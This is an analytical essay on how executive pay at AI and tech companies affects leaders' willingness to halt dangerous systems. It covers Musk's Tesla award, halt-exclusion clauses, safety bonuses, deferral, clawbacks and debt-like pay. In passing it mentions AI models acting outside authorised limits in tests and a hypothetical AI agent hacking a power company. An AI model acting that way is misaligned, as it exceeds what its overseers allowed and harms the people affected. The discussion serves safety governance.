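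However, SpaceX has said that any deal would need Musk's approval. Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that all five directors have long-standing ties to him and that someone familiar with the talks said it was naive to think a deal could happen without his involvement. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, voted against re-electing Denholm in December because it thought she was not independent enough of Musk. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted for her, The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting* reports.

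These committees also have no obvious authority to order a halt. Tesla's committee is reviewing closer ties with SpaceX, including a merger, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). Tesla's full board could give a similar committee the power to stop a project, but that committee would need its own safety experts and direct access to test results, because Musk's recusal would achieve little if it relied on him for both.

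Full recusal could also be dangerous in an emergency, because the chief executive may be the first to learn of a problem. A better rule would let a conflicted leader start a halt immediately but have independent directors decide when it ends and whether staff, chips or research can move to another company the leader owns. This would make it harder for the leader to use a halt to benefit the other company.

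Of these remedies, only selling the second stake removes the financial conflict. This seems practical for Altman, whose authority at OpenAI does not depend on his supplier stakes, although shares in private companies can be hard to sell. Leaving a supplier's board, as he did at Oklo, removes his vote there but not his interest in its share price. Musk would have to give up most of his wealth and eventually his control of SpaceX, and no board could make him do it.

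## Adjusting pay targets so that a halt is not penalised

Even if a board cannot make a leader sell shares, it can change the terms for earning new ones. If a halt would make the company miss a deadline for robots or revenue, the directors could exclude the halted months when judging the result. This is a metric adjustment, a rule or decision that disregards certain events when deciding whether the company met a pay target.

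### Three ways to adjust a target

Directors can write an exclusion into the award when they grant it. Tesla's 2025 agreement with Musk has one for spin-offs. If Tesla spins off a business worth more than $20 billion, every unmet market-value target falls by that business's value. The directors must also adjust a product target if Tesla loses some of its capacity to make the product.

The award protects Musk if Tesla moves dangerous work to another company, but not if Tesla ends that work. Suppose Tesla decided that its robot business, worth $200 billion, was too dangerous to continue. If Tesla spun it off as a separate company, each unmet market-value target would fall by $200 billion, and the directors would have to adjust the robot target. If Tesla closed the business, every target would stay the same.

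Directors can also wait until after a halt to decide whether to adjust the targets. Under Tesla's general stock plan, they can "reduce or waive any performance objectives" for performance shares they have already granted. But an executive deciding whether to order a halt could not rely on them to do so.

The remaining method is to allow more time. Employees who leave Tesla generally have three months to exercise their vested options, or 12 months if they leave because of a disability, but the longer period cannot run past the option's original expiry date. Musk's 2025 award has no extension beyond its ten-year deadline, and adding one would require an amendment signed by Musk and the directors without a personal interest in the award.

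### The outside-event exception in Tesla's award

Musk's agreement has a separate exception for a "covered event", which can excuse missed product targets. The agreement gives the directors a lot of discretion, but it is stricter than Electrek's *Major advisors urge Tesla investors to vote ‘no’ on Musk’s ridiculous $1T* suggests. According to that article, the board could use the exception to grant a tranche "on a whim" if market realities had changed.

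The exception applies only if the event is outside Tesla's control and substantially harms its ability to meet at least one of the three product goals that name an AI product: self-driving subscriptions, robots or robotaxis. Harm to the fourth product goal, 20 million vehicles, doesn't count.

The agreement gives two groups of examples. One is government action or inaction that restricts the design, sale or operation of these products. The other is natural disasters, wars, pandemics and similar events that impair Tesla's operations. The list is not exhaustive, and a rival's cheaper robot might also qualify because Tesla does not control its competitors.

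The board or one of its committees decides whether to adjust the targets, by a majority of the voting directors who have no personal interest in the award. Dorothy Lund, a Columbia law professor, doubts that Tesla's directors are independent enough to make this decision, as Ewing (2025) reported in *Control of Tesla Is at Stake in Vote on Elon Musk’s Pay*. Supporters of the award told Ewing that the board needs some leeway because markets and technology could change over ten years.

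The market-value test still applies under the exception, and it is harder to meet because Tesla's average value must reach the target over the past year as well as over the past six months and 30 days. Musk also cannot use the exception until after 3 September 2028. Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, was therefore right that outside events do not excuse him from the market-value targets.

The agreement is less clear about how many missed milestones one event can excuse. Glass Lewis concluded that Musk could earn "at least the first three tranches" without meeting any operational milestone, according to Ewing. That fits a reading in which each of the three AI goals can count as met. But the clause's main sentence lets Musk earn "one or more" tranches despite having too few milestones, with no upper limit. On this broader reading, a ban on robots could also excuse a missed profit target. The clause's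 heading mentions only product goals, which supports the narrower reading, but another provision forbids using headings to interpret the agreement.

The relief also doesn't depend on how long the event lasts. A six-month ban that did substantial harm could excuse a missed target years later, even though Tesla had lost only six months. (In the proxy summary, the event itself has to happen after the third anniversary of the grant. Under the signed agreement, which takes precedence, only the market-value test has to wait, so a ban in 2027 could count.)

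### Would a voluntary safety halt count?

A halt that Musk or the board chose to order would almost certainly fail the basic condition for adjusting the pay targets, because Tesla controls whether it stops selling its own robots. It is less clear whether a halt would qualify if an outside event led Tesla to make that choice.

| Why Tesla stops selling robots | Would it be a covered event? |
|---|---|
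| A new law bans the sales | Yes, if the ban substantially harms Tesla's ability to meet the goal |
| A regulator never grants a required approval | Probably, because government inaction can count |
| A regulator gives an informal warning, and Tesla stops before receiving an order | Unclear |
| Outside hackers take control of some robots, and Tesla withdraws the rest | Arguable, because Tesla did not control the attack but did choose the response |
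| Tesla's own tests reveal a danger | Almost certainly not |

The difference could be worth billions of dollars to Musk. Suppose that in 2029 Tesla has met two operational milestones and its market value has averaged $3 trillion over all three periods. That value is high enough for three tranches, but he has earned only two. If a new law then banned robot sales, the directors could let him earn the third. It would be worth about $16.4 billion to him after the offset, assuming the share price was the same on vesting and the number of shares had not changed since January 2026. If Tesla stopped the same sales voluntarily, he would have to wait until it met another operational milestone, and he would lose the tranche if it never did.

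Musk would therefore have a financial reason to wait for a regulator to order the halt. He could even ask for the order, though the directors might then reasonably say that the event was not outside Tesla's control. Waiting would be especially dangerous if Tesla's engineers had found a problem the regulator did not know about.

### How an exclusion changes the break-even risk

The leader in the earlier example had $20 billion of stock and a 40% chance of earning a $30 billion award. A halt cut the value of the stock to $16 billion and the chance of the award to 20%, so the leader gained financially from halting only if the accident risk was above about 31%.

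Now suppose an exclusion keeps the chance at 40% after a halt. The award is still worth $12 billion on average, so halting leaves the leader with $28 billion. In billions of dollars, halting pays if:

28 > 32(1 − p)

With the exclusion, the award gives the leader a reason to halt, because a halt no longer reduces its value but an accident would still destroy it. The leader gives up $4 billion by halting and has $32 billion to protect, so the break-even risk falls to 12.5%, below the 20% for stock alone.

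That result depends on the exclusion working perfectly:

| What happens to the award after a halt | A halt pays if the accident risk is above |
|---|---|
| The chance of earning it falls to 20% | 31% |
| The leader thinks the board is equally likely to restore the 40% chance or leave it at 20% | 22% |
| The chance stays at 40%, but the award's shares are worth 20% less | 20% |
| The chance falls to 35% because rivals have caught up | 17% |
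| The chance stays at 40% and the shares keep their value | 12.5% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the last, because the award pays in stock and a halt lowers the stock's price. If the stock never recovers, the exclusion only returns the threshold to what it would be without the award, which is still a large improvement on 31%.

### What a halt exclusion needs

Nothing in Musk's agreement stops the clock for a voluntary safety halt. A clause that did so might read:

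> If the company stops or delays training, releasing or selling an AI system because a test or incident crossed a danger threshold the board had already published, the deadlines in this award stop running on the day the halt begins. Within 60 days, reviewers with no financial stake in the company must decide whether the evidence justified the halt at the time. If they decide it did not, the deadlines will be treated as if they had never stopped. Otherwise the deadlines resume when the halt ends, or earlier if halts under this clause reach 24 months in total. The company will publish the dates, the threshold crossed and the effect on the award.

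**The trigger** has to be specific, because almost any delay could qualify as a response to "safety concerns". One possible threshold is a model acting outside its authorised limits in more than a set share of tests, the kind of failure that reportedly led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A fixed list of triggers may omit the most worrying danger because nobody thought of it. The reviewers could have the power to accept an unlisted danger if it was at least as serious as the listed ones, but this would give them more to argue about.

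Reviewers should confirm a halt after it begins, so that nobody keeps a dangerous system running while waiting for a decision. They should judge the evidence the leader had, not whether the danger turned out to be real. Otherwise a leader who halted over a reasonable suspicion would lose the protection if the suspicion proved wrong, and would learn to wait for certainty. The outside evaluators whom Dario Amodei wants to place inside AI companies could do this job if their pay did not depend on the company's growth.

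**Stopping the clock** restores only the time lost to the halt. In the earlier Tesla example with steady subscription growth, a one-year halt made the company miss the 10 million target by about seven weeks. If the clock stopped for that year, the deadline would move to September 2036, and Tesla would again have more than ten months to spare. Musk would still have to deliver the subscriptions, whereas under the covered-event exception he can be paid without them.

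The 3 September 2030 cut-off for earlier vesting would have to move along with the final deadline, and the directors would have to leave the halted months out of product averages, such as the three-month robotaxi count. The market-value averages should probably stay as they are, so that the leader still earns nothing until investors value the company highly enough.

The two-year limit prevents a leader from extending an award indefinitely. Two years is a long time within a ten-year award, but any limit gives a leader who is close to it, say at 23 months, a reason to restart early. A company could weaken that incentive by giving half-credit for a third year.

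Disclosure lets shareholders check how the directors used the clause. It also discourages false claims of danger, because a company that announces a serious danger may attract regulators and lawsuits. The announcement could leave out technical details that would help someone exploit the flaw.

### Could a leader disguise a failure as a halt?

If a robot is a year late because its hands keep breaking, the leader could announce a safety problem and get an extra year to earn the award. Independent reviewers applying a published threshold would catch a crude attempt, and the clause could exclude any delay that began before the halt.

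A subtler version is harder to stop. A company with many AI systems probably has some real safety problem at any given time, so a leader who is behind schedule could choose a convenient moment to act on one. The reviewers could confirm that the problem was real without knowing the leader's motive.

However, the harm from this abuse seems tolerable. The leader would gain time but no shares, and would still have to meet every target. Shareholders might sometimes pay for a milestone reached late. Without the clause, people outside the company face a greater risk that a leader will put off a justified halt.

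The exclusion is also unlikely to make leaders halt too readily. In the earlier example that counted $1 trillion of harm to other people, a halt was worthwhile for society if the accident risk was above about 3%. Even with a perfect exclusion, the leader's own threshold would be almost four times as high.

### Would investors accept it?

Investors such as Norges Bank Investment Management have good reasons to dislike pay plans that excuse missed targets. According to Electrek, ISS objected that Musk's 2025 award could pay extremely well even if Tesla missed most of its milestones. Adjusting targets for a halt also raises a fairness problem, because shareholders bear the full cost of the halt while the executive is partly protected.

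Most of these complaints are about discretion that directors use after they know the result. Shareholders could read a halt clause before voting if it were written at the start, and it could be much narrower than Tesla's existing exception. Shareholders approved Tesla's award with that exception in it, though many may have disliked the exception and voted yes anyway because they had to accept or reject the whole package.

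The argument about fairness is harder to answer. Boards could reply that the executive's existing shares would still fall along with everyone else's, and that a growth deadline gives the executive, but not ordinary shareholders, an extra reason to avoid a halt. Removing that reason would bring the executive's interests closer to theirs.

### The loss that no adjustment repairs

An exclusion protects only shares that the executive has not yet earned. In the earlier estimates, Musk stood to lose up to $223 billion on shares he already owned and another $29 billion on his 2025 award. A perfect exclusion would remove only the $29 billion, or about 12% of the total. Adding an exclusion to Meta's new options would not reduce Mark Zuckerberg's loss, because he holds none of them.

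An earned tranche can still lose more than half its value before it vests. At a market value of $2 trillion, one tranche of Musk's award is worth about $7 billion to him after the offset. If the share price were 20% lower on the vesting date, the tranche would be worth about $3.3 billion. Extra time to meet the targets would not help, because he would already have met them.

The clause would help hired executives much more, like the one in the earlier example with $20 million in savings and a $50 million award. If the award depended on a deadline, the executive could keep most of it after a halt as long as the share price recovered. This group may grow, since Meridian thinks very large growth awards may become necessary for leading technology companies to motivate and keep executives during the AI race.

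## Pay terms that reward safety or recover pay after harm

A halt exclusion stops an award from punishing a leader who orders a halt, but it doesn't reward anyone for running a safe company or take money from anyone after a disaster. Boards and regulators in other industries have tried to do both.

| Pay term | What changes the pay | Who decides | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score in a bonus | A yearly mark | Directors | Yes, at Microsoft and Boeing among others |
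| Safety condition for the whole bonus | Failing one requirement | Directors or outside reviewers | Yes, in mild forms |
| Deferral and holding periods | A failure that surfaces before the company releases the pay | The company, sometimes under regulators' rules | Yes; UK banks must defer bonuses |
| Clawback after an accounting restatement | Wrong financial results | The company, by recalculating the pay | Yes; US stock exchanges require it |
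| Clawback after safety harm | Harm, misconduct or concealment | Directors | Occasionally |
| Debt-like pay | The company's failure | Nobody; it depends on what creditors recover | Yes, mostly as pensions and deferred salary |

### Rare disasters and hidden incidents

Catastrophes are too rare for a yearly score to show how much risk a leader is taking. If a careful AI company has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a reckless one has a 5% chance, both will probably get through any given year without one.

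| Period | Chance that the careful company has a clean record | Chance that the reckless company does |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 99% | 95% |
| Four years | 96% | 81% |
| Seven years | 93% | 70% |
| Ten years | 90% | 60% |

If both leaders got $1 million for every year without a catastrophe, the careful one would collect $990,000 a year on average and the reckless one $950,000. A $40,000 difference won't change a decision worth billions. Boards therefore score leaders on more frequent events, such as injuries or failed tests, but this helps only if those events become more common as the danger of a catastrophe grows.

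Penalties for incidents also give people a reason to hide them. If reporting an incident would cost a leader $1 million, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, the leader can expect to lose less money by hiding it unless discovery would cost more than $5 million. The simplest remedy is to leave pay alone when the leader reports promptly and cut it only for concealment.

### Safety scores in annual bonuses

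Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security. The technology news site GeekWire describes this as part of an effort to appease regulators and lawmakers after a series of hacks. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) gives the terms for the first full year, which ended in June 2025. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a pay target of about $60 million:

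| Part of Nadella's pay | Target | What determined the payout |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Bonus for financial results | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Bonus for security | $0.75 million | Directors' judgement |
| Bonus for products, customers and culture | $1.5 million | Directors' judgement |
| Performance shares | $50 million | Revenue growth in four areas, adjusted for shareholder return |

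The directors gave Nadella a score of 140% for security, out of a possible 200%, which earned him $1.05 million. With a security score of zero, his cash bonus would have been about $8.5 million instead of $9.56 million. At the 2025 weights, growth in Azure and other cloud services, which include AI, determined $17.5 million of his target pay, 23 times as much as security did. If fixing a security problem had required slowing Azure's growth, he would have been rewarded more for growth than for security.

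The directors justified the score mostly by listing work done. Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its security programme, made progress in all six of the programme's areas, and helped more than 700 rural hospitals. The directors did not publish a formula or deduct a set amount for each breach, so Nadella had little to gain by hiding a breach. But without a formula, outsiders cannot check whether 140% was the right score. Security was the lowest of his three operational marks, though still well above target.

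Directors can cut pay after a failure without a formula. In 2024, before the security score took effect, Nadella asked for a smaller bonus because of Microsoft's security problems, and the board paid him $5.2 million. His latest cash bonus was $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*.

Boeing gave safety a much larger weight. In January 2024 a panel blew off one of its 737 MAX 9 aircraft in flight. Two months later the company said that safety and quality would determine 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division, where financial results had previously counted for 75%. From 2025 it replaced its divisional plans with a single company-wide structure, according to Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026). The update also shows that 93% of the chief executive's target pay in 2025 was variable, so a safety score has to compete with other incentives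 besides the annual bonus.

An aircraft maker can count defects on every plane it builds, which gives directors thousands of observations a year. An AI developer can count how often a model breaks its restrictions in tests. But the developer chooses the tests, and a leader whose bonus depended on the pass rate could choose easier ones.

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the site's low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of its risk of a major accident. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a company can become very good at preventing falls while neglecting the risk of an explosion.

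Five years later, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The company's safety bonus depended on the rate of recordable incidents and their potential severity across all its operations. Transocean told shareholders that 2010 was its best year ever for safety by those measures. It awarded top executives about two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus, and they gave the money to a memorial fund after a public outcry.

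An AI company could get a similar result if it tied executive pay to the rate of harmful chatbot replies. That rate might fall to a record low in the same year that one of the company's AI agents hacked a power company.

Directors can overrule a formula like Transocean's. A dam at Samarco, a Brazilian mining venture half-owned by BHP, collapsed in November 2015 and killed 19 people. BHP's chief executive, Andrew Mackenzie, received no annual bonus for that financial year. Withholding the bonus avoided rewarding him for a disastrous year, but an executive deciding how much to spend on prevention could not have known what the directors would do after a disaster.

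### Evidence on non-financial targets

Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023), in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, studied thousands of listed companies in 21 countries. The share that tied executive pay to environmental, social or governance (ESG) targets rose from at most a few percent around 2011 to roughly a third a decade later. Companies that adopted these targets improved on important environmental and social outcomes, but their financial performance did not improve.

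This is encouraging but does not prove that the targets caused the improvement. A board that has already decided to cut emissions may also add an emissions target to the chief executive's bonus. Institutional investors were also pressing for change, and companies might have responded to them even without a bonus target.

Bebchuk and Tallarita are more sceptical in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022). They found that just over half of S&P 100 companies used ESG measures in chief executives' pay. Most covered narrow parts of a broad goal, which could draw attention away from what the company did not measure. Outsiders could also rarely check the results, so boards could use easy targets to raise pay. Microsoft's security score is open to this second criticism.

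The two papers are compatible. A company can measure its emissions every year, so a target may well help reduce them, but the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe is much harder to measure. The more hopeful evidence therefore applies best to routine safety work, such as fixing known flaws quickly.

Injury figures show how large the reporting problem can be. Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, interviewed and surveyed 110 workers doing similar jobs at three industrial sites. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but over 85% had work-related symptoms and 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties. Some workers feared reprisals, and managers put obstacles in the way of reporting because they wanted to reach a goal of no reported injuries.

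The study covered only three sites, so it cannot show how common this is, and it did not isolate the effect of bonuses. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), found only two studies that had tested whether safety rewards for workers affected reporting, and neither found an effect. Experts it consulted still thought that some programmes could discourage reports. The danger seems greater for an AI chief executive than for a factory worker, because the executive has far more money at stake and more power over what the company records.

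### Making the whole bonus depend on safety

A board that thinks a 10% weight is too small can make safety a condition for receiving any bonus. Under Microsoft's weights, Nadella would lose $750,000 of his target cash bonus if he failed on security. If the whole bonus depended on passing, he would lose $7.5 million, or $57.5 million if the condition also covered his performance shares.

The larger penalty makes hiding an incident more attractive. Directors are also less likely to impose it, since they may be reluctant to cancel $57.5 million over a borderline case. If they always waive the condition, it will be less effective than a modest score they take seriously.

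Boeing's 2024 changes included a mild condition of this kind, which required employees to complete training in product safety and quality to qualify for the annual bonus. A company can easily check whether employees have done this without waiting for an accident, but completing a course doesn't show that a manager will stop a production line.

A condition for AI leaders could likewise cover conduct instead of accidents. Before paying any bonus, reviewers would check three things:

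- The company completed its planned safety tests before every major release.
- Outside evaluators could see the results and speak to staff freely.
- The company reported every serious incident on time.

A reckless leader could fail this condition even in a year when nothing went wrong, which largely solves the problem that disasters are rare. The leader would not lose pay over an incident the company reported, so the condition would also encourage reporting. But a leader could still meet it by completing every test and then ignoring alarming results. Reviewers could reduce that risk by requiring a written reason for each release that went ahead after a failed test.

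### Holding pay back for longer

If an executive receives a bonus in March and a dangerous flaw appears in June, the company has to get the money back. Paying later and cancelling the award if something goes wrong is simpler. For years, British regulators have required banks to do this for "material risk takers", staff whose decisions could seriously damage the bank.

In October 2025 the regulators relaxed the rules considerably. This is how they changed for the most senior managers:

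| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum deferral | Seven years | Four years |
| Further wait after vesting | 6–12 months | None |
| Earliest part-payment | Year three | Year one |
| Amount deferred from a £2 million bonus | £1.2 million | £1.07 million |

The last row reflects two changes described by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Banks used to defer 60% of a bonus above £500,000. They now have to defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest. City A.M.'s *Bankers to get bonuses much sooner as PRA relaxes rules* gives the payment dates, and the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* gives the length of the abolished wait.

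The earlier payments may matter more than the shorter maximum deferral. If a bank paid in equal yearly instalments, senior managers used to wait an average of five years for their deferred money, and they now wait two and a half. If a bad decision had a 5% chance of coming to light each year, it would have about a 30% chance of surfacing within seven years but only about a 19% chance within four, and by then the bank would have released most of the bonus.

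The regulators went further than their original proposal, which was a five-year minimum for certain senior managers, according to the Bank of England's *PS21/25*. Some changes can also apply to unvested bonuses from earlier years, according to A&O Shearman, so bankers who took risks under the old rules may get their money sooner than they expected. At the same time, the regulators strongly encouraged banks to make bonuses reflect failures of risk management.

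Britain made the change partly to bring its rules closer to those of other major financial centres. A country that made its AI companies defer executive pay for ten years could face similar pressure if foreign rivals paid their executives after three.

Some American companies already make executives wait longer for stock, though not for safety reasons. A&O Shearman reports that Amazon has long paid executives mostly in stock that vests over five years or more, and that it praised ISS for accepting such awards. A longer wait gives executives some incentive to avoid a disaster even if directors cannot cancel the shares, because a disaster would lower the shares' value.

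A company could require leaders to keep their shares for several years after they leave, so that a chief executive couldn't launch a risky system, retire and sell before its faults appeared. But those leaders would still lose money if a halt lowered the share price. Deferred cash avoids this problem because a halt doesn't change its value, and directors can still cancel it if they find that the leader concealed a danger.

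### Clawbacks for bad accounts and for harm

A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already delivered. Most American clawback policies exist because of a rule the SEC adopted in 2022, which concerns accounting errors, not safety. When a listed company corrects a material error in its accounts, it must recover any incentive pay above what its executives would have received under the correct figures. The rule covers the three financial years before the company needed the correction, and it applies even to executives who did nothing wrong.

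If a chief executive receives $10 million for reaching a revenue target, and the corrected revenue would have earned only $6 million, the company must recover the $4 million difference. If the company's accounts are accurate but its AI system injures thousands of people, the rule does not require the company to recover any pay. The cover page of Microsoft's annual report (2026) has a box to tick if a correction to its accounts required the company to consider recovering pay, but no similar box for a dangerous product.

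Some companies go beyond the SEC rule. Microsoft, for example, can also recover pay after misconduct. Its policy might cover a leader who lied about test results, but probably not one who honestly misjudged them and released a dangerous model.

The best-known large clawback that did not depend on a restatement was at Wells Fargo. In September 2016, US regulators fined the bank because its staff had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The chief executive, John Stumpf, gave up about $41 million of unvested stock that month, and the board recovered another $28 million in 2017. Most of this was stock he had not yet received, which illustrates why it helps to hold pay back. The bank acted late, since the Los Angeles Times had reported on its sales practices in 2013.

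A safety clawback for an AI company would need a trigger, a time limit and someone independent to make the decision. If harm alone triggered it, a leader who discovered a fault after release would have a reason to keep quiet until the time limit passed. A better clawback would recover the most pay for hiding evidence, less for ignoring it, and none if the leader reported the fault and promptly halted sales. If a leader hid evidence, the time limit should start when the company discovers the concealment.

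Clawbacks cannot make a company pay for a catastrophe. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is not true of catastrophic or existential harm. It calls instead for licensing and testing before release. This is a strong objection to relying on clawbacks alone, although they are mainly meant to deter executives from taking the risk, not to compensate victims. They can deter executives only if those executives expect the company, and someone willing to enforce the policy, to survive.

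Clawbacks also reach only pay, so they would barely touch the wealth of founders who own most of their shares outright.

### Pay that behaves like debt

A lender gets back a fixed amount however well the company does, but may lose almost everything if it fails. Executives hold similar claims when the company owes them a pension or deferred salary and has not put the money out of creditors' reach. Edmans and Liu call these claims "inside debt" in their 2011 paper of that name.

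Debt-like pay makes a halt more attractive because a halt normally leaves its value unchanged. Take an executive with $20 million of stock, which a halt would cut to $16 million. With the stock alone, the break-even accident risk is 20%, as before. Now add $20 million of deferred pay that the company will owe after a halt but could not pay after an accident. In millions of dollars, halting pays if:

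36 > 40(1 − p)

The threshold falls to 10%. A bonus payable only if the company stayed solvent would have the same effect in this example, but Edmans and Liu prefer debt because its value also depends on how much creditors recover. If creditors would recover 30 cents on the dollar, the threshold would be about 12%, but the executive would still have $6 million to protect when failure looked likely, while the solvency bonus would be worth almost nothing. Edmans and Liu also found that giving a manager equal percentages of the company's debt and equity is usually inefficient, because equity does more to encourage effort.

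In *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, Bebchuk and Spamann (2010) made a similar proposal for banks. They suggested tying executives' pay to a fixed percentage of the combined value of the bank's shares, preferred shares and bonds, so that executives would also lose money when bondholders did. Executives paid only in shares share in all the gains from a gamble but only part of the losses. For example, if a bank funds $100 of assets with $95 of debt and $5 of shareholders' money and then loses $20, shareholders lose $5 and depositors, bondholders or taxpayers lose the other $15.

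Some evidence suggests that executives with debt-like pay behave more cautiously. *Seeking Safety* (Cassell, Huang and colleagues, 2012) found that companies whose chief executives held more of this pay had less volatile share prices, spent less on research, carried less debt and were more diversified. As with the research on options, the link may exist because cautious companies choose this kind of pay. Lower financial risk also does not necessarily mean safer products.

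The idea only partly applies to AI companies. People harmed by an AI system do not own the developer's bonds, so a bond-linked award would not reflect their losses unless lawsuits or fines brought the company close to failure. If an accident hurt thousands of people but left the company able to pay its debts, the executive would not lose any deferred salary.

Debt-like pay could discourage a long halt. According to the Common Dreams article, about 80% of Anthropic's computing commitments cannot be cancelled. If a halt at a company with heavy fixed costs carried a 10% risk of bankruptcy, the executive in the example would keep an average of $32.4 million after halting, and the threshold would rise from 10% back to 19%. Debt-like pay therefore works best for short halts at companies with plenty of cash.

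### Proposals aimed at AI companies

In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on a resolution that, according to a press release from its organisers (PR Newswire, 2026), asked the board to assess whether it could tie senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. The adviser Proxy Impact filed it for the shareholder Lisette Cooper. Thirteen other investors with $800 million of Meta stock joined them. Courts had found Meta liable in two child-safety cases two months before the vote.

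The resolution could not have passed against Mark Zuckerberg's votes, and even if it had, it would only have produced an assessment. A child-safety score would also share the weaknesses of other bonus measures. If it counted reports of abuse, Meta could improve its score by making abuse harder to report. Surveys of young users by an outside organisation would be harder to manipulate.

Shareholders have asked AI companies for many other things. Most AI-related proposals from 2022 to 2025 dealt with social matters such as misinformation, child safety, workers' rights and the use of data, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (2025). Support for them held up better than support for environmental and social proposals in general. Child safety was still on the agenda in 2026, along with subjects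 such as visa policy and climate goals, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reports that the four shareholder proposals on the agenda for Microsoft's annual meeting on 8 December 2026 concern climate reporting, human rights checks, data operations in conflict zones, and separating the roles of chair and chief executive. None would increase the 10% weight on security.

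A shareholder proposal for safety-linked pay would probably fail at most companies. About 7% of the shareholder proposals voted on in 2026 won a majority, half the previous year's share, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season*. Some investors want to remove non-financial measures from pay altogether. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* reports that conservative shareholders filed proposals to separate executive pay from ESG metrics in each of the past three years. An AI safety measure might avoid this opposition if its supporters presented it as protection against a ruinous accident.

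Governments and company leaders have concentrated on tools other than pay. Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, its main terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms would not change what a leader earns, but an external auditor could check the conditions for a safety bonus, which would be better than leaving that to management.

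Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, would go much further. It includes government power to block unsafe models, mandatory safety thresholds, evaluators inside companies and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That account mentions no measures on pay. If a regulator could block a release, the leader's pay would matter less to the final decision, though it could still affect how openly the company shared its test results.

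Mandatory incident reporting would support almost any of these pay terms. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A board could tie the annual bonus to meeting that deadline, and a whistleblower or regulator could later show whether the company met it.
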